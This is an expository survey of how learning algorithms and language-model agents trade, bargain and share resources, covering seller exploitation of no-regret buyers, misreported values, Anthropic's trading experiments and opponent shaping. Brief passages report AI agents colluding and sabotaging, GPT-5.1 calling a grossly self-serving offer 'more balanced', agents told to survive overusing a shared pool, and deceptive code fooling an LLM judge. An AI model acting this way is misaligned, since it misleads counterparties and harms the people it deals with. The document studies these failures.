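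Limiting the data that agents share is another option, and Keppo and colleagues connect their results to the US government's case against RealPage, a supplier of rental pricing software. But hiding rivals' prices does not always keep prices down. In one of Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learnt from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. It raised its prices after its rival did and earned 71% of the profit.

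### How a seller can exploit a no-regret buyer

A seller's software can also exploit a buyer's. Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao, Jon Schneider and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2018 that a seller can take nearly all the surplus from buyers who use some standard no-regret algorithms, including multiplicative weights. These algorithms favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, so a seller can make an action look good with generous offers, then worsen the terms while the algorithm still favours it.

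Suppose a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 2 to the buyer in half of the rounds and 1 in the other half, in random order, and only the buyer knows which. With one fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1,200, for example by charging 1 every time. At that price, the buyer keeps a surplus of 600.

Now suppose the buyer's software keeps a running total of what buying has earned at each value, and buys as long as that total is positive. The seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and charges 4 for the next 600. Assume each value comes up 300 times in each half.

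| | When the item is worth 2 | When the item is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from free items** | 300 × 2 = 600 | 300 × 1 = 300 |
| **Loss per item at a price of 4** | 2 | 3 |
| **Purchases before the total reaches zero** | 300 | 100 |
| **Total paid to the seller** | 1,200 | 400 |
| **Buyer's final surplus** | 0 | 0 |

The seller earns 1,600 and the buyer's net gain is zero. The buyer still has no regret, because never buying would also have earned zero, and always buying would have earned zero when the item was worth 2 and lost 600 when it was worth 1. Total welfare is 1,600 instead of the 1,800 available at a fixed price of 1, because 200 items go unsold. Braverman and colleagues proved that with a more elaborate set of offers, a seller can get arbitrarily close to the full 1,800.

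A better algorithm can prevent this. When the item was worth 2, the buyer would have done better to copy the purchases it made when the item was worth 1. It would have received 300 items free and bought only 100 at a price of 4, for a surplus of 600 − 200 = 400. Braverman and colleagues designed a no-regret algorithm that also learns from this kind of comparison, and proved that a seller facing it can earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price.

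The example also depends on the buyer paying more than the item is worth. In auctions where bidding above one's value never helps, a buyer can rule out such bids. The seller can then no longer always take nearly everything, but can still sometimes earn far more than with a fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. A firm that buys bidding software should therefore ask both whether it has low regret and how it performs against a seller who knows the algorithm.

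### Misreporting to one's own bidding agent

Someone who uses a bidding agent usually has to tell it what the item is worth. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed in 2022 that when the agents learn from repeated auctions, users may do better by misreporting that value, even in a second-price auction, where honest bidding is always a best response.

Suppose Alice values the item at 10 and Bob values it at 9. If both report these values to their agents, Alice's agent learns to bid high enough to win almost every time. Bob's agent then earns nothing from any losing bid, so it has no reason to prefer bidding 9 to bidding 3, and its bids remain spread out. Alice pays less on average than the 9 she would pay if Bob bid his value himself.

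Bob can do better by telling his agent that the item is worth 20. His agent then learns to win, while the bids of Alice's agent remain spread out below 10. If those bids average 6, Bob pays an average of 6 for an item worth 9 to him and gains 3 a round, compared with nothing when he was honest. Total welfare falls from 10 to 9 because the item goes to Bob instead of Alice, who values it more. Alice also has a reason to exaggerate, so the users are now playing a new game in which they choose what values to report to their agents.

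Kolumbus and Nisan found that in first-price auctions, by contrast, users do best to report their true values to their agents. An auction that is strategy-proof when people bid directly can therefore give worse incentives than a first-price auction when learning agents bid for them. An auctioneer would need to know which agents people use before relying on either format. The values recorded by those agents may also be unreliable evidence for estimating welfare.

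## Judging outcomes when language models trade and share resources for people

Someone who uses a bidding agent gives it one number, the value of the item. A language model can take on less precisely defined tasks, such as selling a bicycle or finding a good book, but it has to infer from a conversation what its principal (the person it acts for) wants. If people do badly in a market of such agents, the agents may have misread their principals' preferences, played badly, or each played well for its own principal at the expense of the group.

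### Three causes of loss

Suppose Nina has two jars of honey and Omar has two loaves of bread. Nina values each jar at 1 and each loaf at 4, and Omar values them the other way round. The best outcome is for them to swap everything.

| What their agents do | Nina's gain | Omar's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap both jars for both loaves** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Refuse to trade, because Nina's agent has her values the wrong way round** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
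| **Swap one jar for one loaf and stop there** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Swap one jar for both loaves** | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The second row shows a misreading and the third shows poor play. In the last row, Nina's agent serves her well by getting her 7 instead of 6, but the total falls because she keeps a jar that is worth 1 to her and 4 to Omar. A more skilful agent would not prevent this loss, and might be quicker to spot the chance to cause it.

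Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood formalised this kind of problem in 2024 as a delegation game, in which agents play but the analyst measures welfare by the payoffs of the principals they act for. They distinguish control (whether each agent acts as its principal would want) from cooperation (whether the agents work well together). Either can fail because preferences conflict or because agents lack ability.

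Success in one respect doesn't make up for failure in another. Suppose the two agents cooperated perfectly to maximise total gains, but Nina's agent still had her values the wrong way round. Both people would then appear to value a jar at 4 and a loaf at 1, so the agents would find nothing to gain from trading.

### What an agent learns from a short conversation

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well AI agents understood the people they traded for. Employees in six offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each brought in a book to give away. Each person chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and a Claude agent then traded for them on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked 10 books, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with their agent's.

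The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent put about 27 in the right order, compared with an average of 22.5 by random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose two people would each prefer the other's book, and each agent independently has a 61% chance of recognising this. Both agents will approve the swap only 37% of the time, however well they negotiate. If both people prefer their own book, the agents will still approve the swap 15% of the time. Agents may do better than this when a person strongly prefers one of the books.

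The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Interviewing people for longer, or asking them to confirm each swap, is therefore more promising than improving how the agents haggle. People may also forget to mention facts that matter. In an earlier experiment, where interviews lasted less than ten minutes, one person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

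### When some people have better agents

That earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), also tested how much the choice of model matters. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, with a budget of $100 each. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

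The researchers also secretly ran three other versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of the four versions, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

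| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals completed per person** | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| **Price received for the same item** | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| **Price paid for the same item** | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| **Chance that a listed item sells** | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| **Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7** | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The researchers assigned the models at random but not the deals, so the estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising buyers and sellers.

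A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing total welfare. Extra deals can raise the total, but Opus users may have made deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The four markets closed 782 deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, closed 186 of them, so the three unofficial ones averaged about 199. These figures don't suggest that stronger agents increased trade overall, although they don't separate the second all-Opus market from the two mixed ones. The clearest effect of unequal agents was therefore to shift money towards the people with better agents.

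Participants did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference. But if people can't tell that a weak agent is costing them money, they have little reason to replace it, and satisfaction surveys will not reveal the problem.

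Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for this. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. In Project Swap, too, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, a change of wording moved prices substantially, perhaps because it changed the agents' goals and not just their manner.

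Prices also leave out the effort people save. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe people who adopt agents as trading off decision quality against effort. Someone who gets $3 less for a lamp but avoids an evening of haggling may be better off. Of the participants Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service, though these were volunteers who worked for an AI company.

### Letting agents see the other side's values

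In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave every agent its own exact values, so misread preferences could not cause losses. They told each agent to maximise its own gain and varied how much it knew about the others. With the least information, an agent knew only its own values. With coarse information, it also knew how the others' values ranked, such as which good its trading partner preferred. With full information, it knew everyone's exact values. The researchers tested ten language models, mostly against copies of themselves.

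The main measure is the share of possible gains that the agents realised. If S is the total gain from an outcome,

W = [S(actual outcome) − S(no trade)] / [S(best possible outcome) − S(no trade)].

When Nina and Omar's agents swap one jar for one loaf, W is 6/12, or 50%. The researchers also calculated Q, the same score for the best offer made that would have left neither side worse off than no trade. Q − W is the loss from good offers that the agents failed to turn into deals.

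More information helped some models and harmed others:

| Market and model | W with coarse information | W with full information |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade in two goods** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| **Double auction** | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
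| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

### Why disclosure stopped auction trades

In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one ask, all at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest bid with the second lowest ask, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

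The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that private information can make two traders miss deals that would benefit both. Disclosing that information doesn't always help, because it also lets each side see how much it could demand. Suppose a buyer values an item at 70 and the seller's cost is 40, so a trade would produce a gain of 30. If each tries to keep a third of the gain, the buyer bids 60, the seller asks 50, and they trade at 55. If each tries to keep two-thirds, the buyer bids 50, the seller asks 60, and they don't trade. They can trade only if the shares they demand add up to no more than the whole gain.

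A seller who knows only their own cost of 40 takes a big risk by asking 60, because the buyer might value the item at 55. A seller who can see that the buyer values it at 70 knows that 60 leaves room for a deal. A buyer who can see the seller's cost can reason the same way about a bid of 50. With full information, any price from 40 to 70 is an equilibrium if both name it, but they have no chance to agree on one. There is also an equilibrium with no trade, with a bid of 40 and an ask of 70, as in the earlier example of trading at the midpoint.

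The prices in the experiment fit this explanation. With full information, sellers set prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers offered further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The prices submitted by Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 still formed pairs that could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains, but the agents demanded too much from their partners.

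Full information reduced the number of trades for nine of the ten models in markets where even the last worthwhile trade was worth a lot, and made no difference for Claude Sonnet 5. In markets where that trade was worth little, full information increased the number of trades for several models. This pattern makes sense if agents demand more when they can see that there is more to take.

Full information lowered auction performance between different models as well as between copies of the same model. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, and performance fell in all six combinations, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points.

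### Why disclosure helped some traders

The trading experiments resembled Nina and Omar's exchange, except that the agents could talk. Two agents sent up to eight messages in total in each market. Each model was tested in 90 different markets at each level of information. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents made the same three exchanges as in the honey and bread example. With the least information, they swapped one unit for one and achieved 50% of the possible gain. With coarse information, they swapped two for two and achieved all of it. With full information, one agent gave one unit for two, and their combined gain fell to 75% of what was possible.

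If Nina's agent knows only that Omar prefers honey to bread, an offer of one jar for both loaves is risky, because he may not think a jar is worth two loaves. Once it knows his exact values, it can calculate that he would still gain 2. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if, compared with the previous offer, it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the other side's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more scope for this, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

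Despite that one market, Claude Sonnet 5 did better overall with exact values. So did GPT-6 Luna, although it made more extractive counteroffers too. With coarse information, these two models had realised only about 70% of the possible gains, so exact values could help them find much better trades. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had already realised more than 97%, so the extra detail was mainly useful for claiming a larger share.

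By the same reasoning, exact values should help more when good trades are harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, full information improved the best offer for all ten models and the final outcome for nine of them. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full information in the two-good markets, reached 80.4% of the possible gains with it here, up from 63.8% without it.

Agents can also find out what they need by talking. Extending conversations from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's realised gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents began with the least information, but by only 2.8 points when they began with full information. Talking also carries risks. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer that raised its own share from 26.7% to 93.3% as "more balanced". The other agent objected, and they reached a fairer deal.

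Who receives the information also matters. In a separate test, a mediator with the exact values proposed trades that would maximise the total, and both agents had to accept. The outcomes were close to the optimum. In the same markets, agents who negotiated directly did better with coarse information than with full information.

These results are better evidence about how disclosure works than about how much it would cost in a real market. The researchers designed the trading markets to include opportunities for extraction and told the agents to pursue only their own gains. The confidence intervals cover variation between markets, but not variation in a model's answers if it faced the same market again.

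### More agreements, less equal shares

In a third experiment, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item. If they agreed on a price between the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v, the total gain was always v − c, so the price p only determined how they shared it. The researchers therefore used a score that rewards both agreement and balance:

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

An equal split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, and no deal scores 0. With four messages, moving from coarse to full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%. But the average score among agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, which corresponds to a split of about 94–6.

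Whether disclosure helped depends on the welfare measure. Measured as the sum of gains, with every market weighted equally, welfare rose from 70% to 93% of the maximum. But the balanced score, with failed negotiations counted as zero, fell from about 0.59 to 0.22. A platform that tracked only how many deals its agents closed would report a clear improvement.

The agent that started also made the last offer. If both sides know c and v and care only about their own gains, the responder should accept any gain, so in equilibrium the starter takes almost everything. With two messages, GPT-5.1 behaved almost exactly this way. Sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they started and 0.4% when they responded.

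Longer conversations do not change this prediction, because the starter can always wait to make the last offer. But they made most models' agreements more equal. With full information, GPT-6 Sol's average score among agreements rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. Grok 4.7 stayed much closer to the equilibrium, and its sellers still got 98.7% when they started a six-message negotiation. Equilibrium theory would therefore have predicted how gains are shared well for some models and poorly for others.

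More information also prevented some clear mistakes. In 8.9% of negotiations with the least information and 5.6% with coarse information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal. It never did so with full information. It always knew its own value or cost, so the errors came from how it negotiated rather than from misunderstanding what the principal wanted.

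### Public goods games with language models

When agents share a resource, the third cause of loss is built into the rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven language models play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent first chose between a community with sanctions and one without, as in Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment with people. It then had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its community's project. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6, the multiplier Fehr and Gächter had used.

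Members of the community with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. When nobody uses sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens per round if all contribute everything, and 40 at the equilibrium, where nobody contributes.

The researchers compared standard models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When the average contribution is c, the average payoff before any sanctions is 40 + 0.6c. The table compares that figure with what the agents actually earned.

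| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff before sanctions | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
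| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads models towards choices that are rational for the individual and bad for the group. The payoffs make that conclusion less clear because they also depend on punishment. A reward moves a token from one agent to another and leaves the average unchanged, but each token spent on punishment destroys four. The difference between the last two columns is therefore roughly the average loss from punishment.

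For o3-mini at high effort, that cost was more than 10 tokens per agent per round. Its groups contributed more than those at low or medium effort, but punished so much that their payoff fell below the equilibrium. The o1-mini groups also fell below it, because they contributed little and also punished. GPT-4o had the highest payoff with only the fourth highest contributions, because it hardly punished at all. Ranking these models by contribution would therefore give a different order from ranking them by payoff. Contributions also varied widely for some models, so small differences between models mean little.

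All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking may not apply to their successors. Newer models can still do badly together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. It finds that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

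In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the programmer snats describes an informal test in which agents running GPT-5.6, a newer reasoning model, shared a pool of the tokens they needed to keep running. The agents reportedly reproduced the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource because each bears only part of the harm. But each agent had instructions to live as long as possible, which gave it a selfish goal from the start. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, so comparing the two tests doesn't show whether reasoning models have become more or less cooperative by default.

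A cooperative default may not last once agents act for people who can change the agents' instructions. Suppose all seven agents belong to one community without sanctions and contribute all 20 tokens. A user who tells their agent to contribute nothing gains 15.4 tokens, because they save 20 and lose only 4.6 in returns from the project. The other six users also lose 4.6 each, or 27.4 in total. Every user has the same reason to change the instructions, and if they all do, each earns 40 tokens instead of 52. Each agent would then be doing what its user asked, but all seven users would be worse off than if the agents had ignored those instructions and contributed.

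## Building learning agents and mediators that reach better outcomes

If agents follow their users' instructions and all the users end up worse off, making the agents more obedient won't help. A designer has to change how the agents learn, what they can commit to, or the rules they face.

### The content-or-discontent rule

A wind farm's owner wants to maximize the farm's total power, but a turbine that extracts more energy slows the wind for the turbines behind it. Engineers understand this interaction too poorly to calculate the best settings. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) proposes a learning rule for such cases. Each player observes only its own actions and payoffs, but in the long run the group spends most of its time at the combination of actions with the highest total payoff, even if that combination is not an equilibrium.

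Payoffs are scaled to be at least 0 and below 1. Each player remembers a benchmark action and payoff, and is either "content" or "discontent".

- A content player repeats its benchmark action, but with a tiny probability εᶜ it tries another one. The exponent c is at least the number of players.
- A discontent player picks an action at random.
- A content player whose action and payoff both match the benchmark stays content. In every other case, the player takes its latest action and payoff u as the new benchmark. It is then content with probability ε^(1 − u) and discontent otherwise.

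Higher payoffs therefore make players more likely to settle. If n discontent players try a combination with total payoff W, they all become content at once with probability ε^(n − W), which is largest where W is largest. For Bill and Rose, dividing every payoff by 4 gives the right scale:

| Outcome | Total scaled payoff | Chance that both settle | With ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both give** | 1 | ε | 1 in 10,000 |
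| **One gives** | 0.75 | ε^1.25 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Both keep** | 0.5 | ε^1.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The swap lasts even though each of them could gain by keeping. If Bill keeps, Rose's payoff drops to zero and she almost certainly becomes discontent. She then starts choosing at random, which changes Bill's payoff and soon makes him discontent too. The search starts again and will most likely end at another swap. The result depends on discontent spreading, so every group smaller than the whole population must be able to affect someone outside it, a condition Marden and colleagues call interdependence.

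The rule can be extremely slow. With ε = 0.0001 and c = 2, Bill and Rose each experiment once in 100 million rounds. If they start content with keeping their caps, they will both keep them for 50 million rounds on average, or more than a year and a half at one round per second. A larger ε speeds up the search but makes poor outcomes more common.

The original rule lacked a convergence guarantee, which Menon and Baras (2013) addressed in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) later extended the welfare result to payoffs with random noise.

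### Adding one-bit messages

Players can search more systematically if they can tell one another whether they are content. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) presents a method based on this idea for stochastic games, in which players' current actions affect the situation they face later.

The agents explore in phases. In each phase, every agent picks a strategy at random, uses it for a few hundred rounds, and estimates both its own payoff and what its best reply would have earned. If the best reply would have earned much more, the agent signals "discontent". Otherwise it signals "content" with a probability that rises with its payoff. Among the combinations of strategies where no agent could earn much more by switching, the one with the greatest welfare is therefore the most likely to make all agents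 signal "content". Each agent counts how often this happened with each of its strategies and eventually commits to the one with the highest count.

The designer decides how large a temptation to deviate is acceptable. A tolerance near zero restricts the search to equilibria, while a very large one lets agents look for the highest welfare overall. Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the group's cumulative welfare loss, compared with the best acceptable outcome, grows only logarithmically with time, apart from a small loss per round that arises because agents judge each strategy while the others are still experimenting.

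In the simulations, three agents approached the target after a million phases of 200 or 250 rounds each. They had only 19,683 combinations of strategies to choose from, so a million phases was enough to try each combination about 50 times. The method reduces the need for communication but does little to reduce the need for experimentation.

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) adapts the method to networks with unreliable links. Agents pass their neighbours a table of recent signals from the whole group, so a signal lost in one phase can arrive later by another route. In simulations with seven agents, where each link failed 10% of the time, tables covering five phases worked almost as well as full communication. Tables covering only three phases made progress slower and less consistent.

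### One player who ignores the rule

All these results assume that everybody follows the same rule. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) examines what happens to the original version if one player does not follow the rule.

Suppose Rose's agent malfunctions and chooses at random. Bill's payoff keeps changing, so he remains discontent and also chooses at random. All four outcomes are then equally common, and their total payoff averages 3. That is less than the 4 they would get from swapping but more than the 2 at equilibrium.

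Suppose instead that Bill's agent always gives, which is his part in the best outcome. Rose's agent is then effectively the only one still searching. It settles on keeping, because that earns her 3 instead of 2, and Bill gets nothing.

With three players the damage can be greater. In one of Shah and Marden's examples, the third player is stuck on the action it would take at the optimum. The first player's payoff then doesn't depend on the second's action, so the first chooses what is best for itself, and total welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.2. No other rule based only on a player's own actions and payoffs could avoid this loss in every game, because the first player would see the same payoffs in a game where its selfish choice was best for the group.

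A player can also exploit the rule deliberately. Suppose Bill's software follows the rule but falsifies his payoffs, recording 0.1 instead of 2 for a swap, 0.05 instead of 1 when both keep, and 3.5 instead of 3 when only Rose gives. The recorded payoffs then total 2.1 for a swap and 3.5 when only Rose gives, so the rule leads the pair to the second outcome, where Bill actually gets 3 and Rose gets nothing. Shah and Marden use this trick to prove that, for any rule of this type that always maximises welfare, some player in some game has a reason to abandon it.

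Kiremitci and colleagues note that even when agents send only one-bit messages, an agent can still increase its own weight in the group's objective by changing a private setting. Rules of this kind therefore suit turbines with a single owner much better than agents that represent people with competing interests.

### Anticipating how another player learns

In opponent shaping, a learning agent takes into account how its current behaviour affects what the other players will later learn to do. An ordinary learning agent treats those players as part of a fixed environment.

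Suppose Bill and Rose play every day. Rose gives her cap with probability q. Bill gives only on days after Rose gave, and then with probability r, so he gives on a share rq of days. Their average payoffs are

Bill: 1 + 2q − rq,

Rose: 1 + 2rq − q.

If Bill's agent treats q as fixed, it will lower r, since each gift lowers his payoff by 1. Rose's agent raises q only while r is above 1/2. So r falls, then q falls, and Bill and Rose both end up keeping their caps.

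Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a different update in 2018, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. If Rose's agent takes steps of size η, its next step changes q by Δq = η(2r − 1). Bill's agent includes this effect and moves r in the direction of

∂(Bill's payoff)/∂r + [∂(Bill's payoff)/∂q] × [∂Δq/∂r] = −q + (2 − r) × 2η.

With η = 0.1, r = 0.4 and q = 0.2, this is −0.2 + 0.32 = 0.12. Bill's agent now raises r, because the extra gifts teach Rose's agent to give more often.

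When LOLA agents learned against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they rediscovered tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and defects only after the other has defected. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this surprised the researchers, because ordinary learners had kept defecting.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) summarises LOLA's practical limits. LOLA assumes that the agent knows the opponent's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of how one gradient affects another, and looks only one update ahead. In 2022, a method called M-FOS removed the need for a model of the opponent by treating the opponent's whole learning process as a longer game. In 2024, SHAPER simplified this approach to use a single neural network.

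### Whether shaping helps the group

Two agents that shape each other may learn to cooperate, but when only one shapes the other, it can keep most of the gain. In the example above, if only Bill's agent uses the LOLA update, play settles at r = 1/2 and q = 0.3. Bill then averages 1.45 and Rose averages 1, which is what she would get if both always kept. A more far-sighted agent would hold r just above 1/2 until Rose's agent learned to give every day. Bill would then average about 2.5 and Rose about 1. Their total would be 3.5, up from 2 if both always kept, and nearly all of the increase would go to Bill.

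A learner can also do worse when its opponent shapes how it learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on 20-round games. An ordinary learner updated after every game, while a shaper updated only after every five, so the shaper could learn how its play affected the other's updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners learned to defect and earned 1 a round each, but an ordinary learner facing a shaper earned only 0.1. Always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1, so a no-regret learner would have avoided this loss in the long run.

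The same method raised joint welfare in a stag hunt and in a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma. The difference comes from the shaper's incentives. In a stag hunt, the shaper's best outcome is also best for the other player, but in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best by defecting while the other player cooperates.

Shah and Marden's 2026 paper describes a similar weakness in the content-or-discontent rule. Suppose Rose follows that rule, and Bill uses a variant under which he settles only when he gets his highest possible payoff. At any other outcome he soon starts choosing at random again, which changes Rose's payoff and makes her discontent. The only lasting outcome is the one in which she gives and he keeps. An agent designed to maximise everyone's welfare can therefore be easy for agents without that goal to exploit.

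### Programs that read each other's code

A commitment can protect a cooperative player from exploitation. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program that gives if the other program is an exact copy of itself and keeps otherwise. Both give, and each gets 2. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program keeps and she gets at most 1. Mutual giving is therefore an equilibrium of a single round, which it is not when they choose actions directly.

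Exact matching is brittle because one extra space in the code would end cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program that searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program, because a sound proof system never proves anything false.

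It is less obvious what two copies will do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this reasoning. By Löb's theorem in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So if the programs may search for long enough proofs, they find a proof of P and both cooperate.

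Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, replicator dynamics led to more cooperation when programs could learn more about each other. Cooperation between programs may still harm people outside the game, as it can when sellers coordinate on prices.

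Reading code is also difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs, code analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

Language models may be better at interpreting an opponent's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to judge what the code will do without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs, and populations of models with cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising goals converged to approximate program equilibria. Convergence alone is weak evidence of high welfare, because mutual defection is also a program equilibrium.

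This version lacks the guarantee of a proof because a model's judgement can be wrong. Suppose Bill's and Rose's programs each give if a language model judges that the other will cooperate, and the model recognises an honest program 90% of the time. If both programs are honest, each person averages 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If Rose instead submits a program that looks cooperative but never gives, and it fools the model with probability m, she averages 1 + 2m. She therefore does better by cheating if the deception works more than 45% of the time. A designer would need to test the model against programs written to deceive it.

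### Mediating the choice of agents

People usually choose an agent before it interacts with other people's agents, and these choices are themselves a game. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that platforms intervene at this stage. In their example, two firms each choose a strong or a cheap model to negotiate for them. The second firm can also give its agent a price tool, which improves efficiency but costs money and shifts bargaining power towards that firm. Each cell lists the first firm's payoff first.

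| Second firm's choice | First firm uses a strong model | First firm uses a cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

In the only equilibrium, both firms use cheap models and the second adds the tool, for a total of 7.80. Both would do better with strong models and no tool, for a total of 8.14. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. The second firm gets slightly less, 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it might oppose the ban or move to another platform.

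Madmon and Tennenholtz also used existing data on bargaining between 13 language models. They treated a model's average result against each of the others as the payoff from choosing it. Without intervention, the only equilibrium had a total welfare of about 0.073. If the platform offered only Gemini models, excluding an outdated one, welfare rose by 11.26%. If it included the outdated model, however, there was a second equilibrium with lower welfare than in the unrestricted market.

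A more flexible scheme kept every model available, recommended a pair of models, and paid vouchers if both people followed the recommendation. Welfare rose by about 0.02, or 29.6%, to about 0.095. The vouchers cost about 0.007 on average, and subtracting all of that would still leave welfare about 20% higher than without the scheme. Unlike the absolute gain, these percentages depend on where the welfare scale's zero is set.

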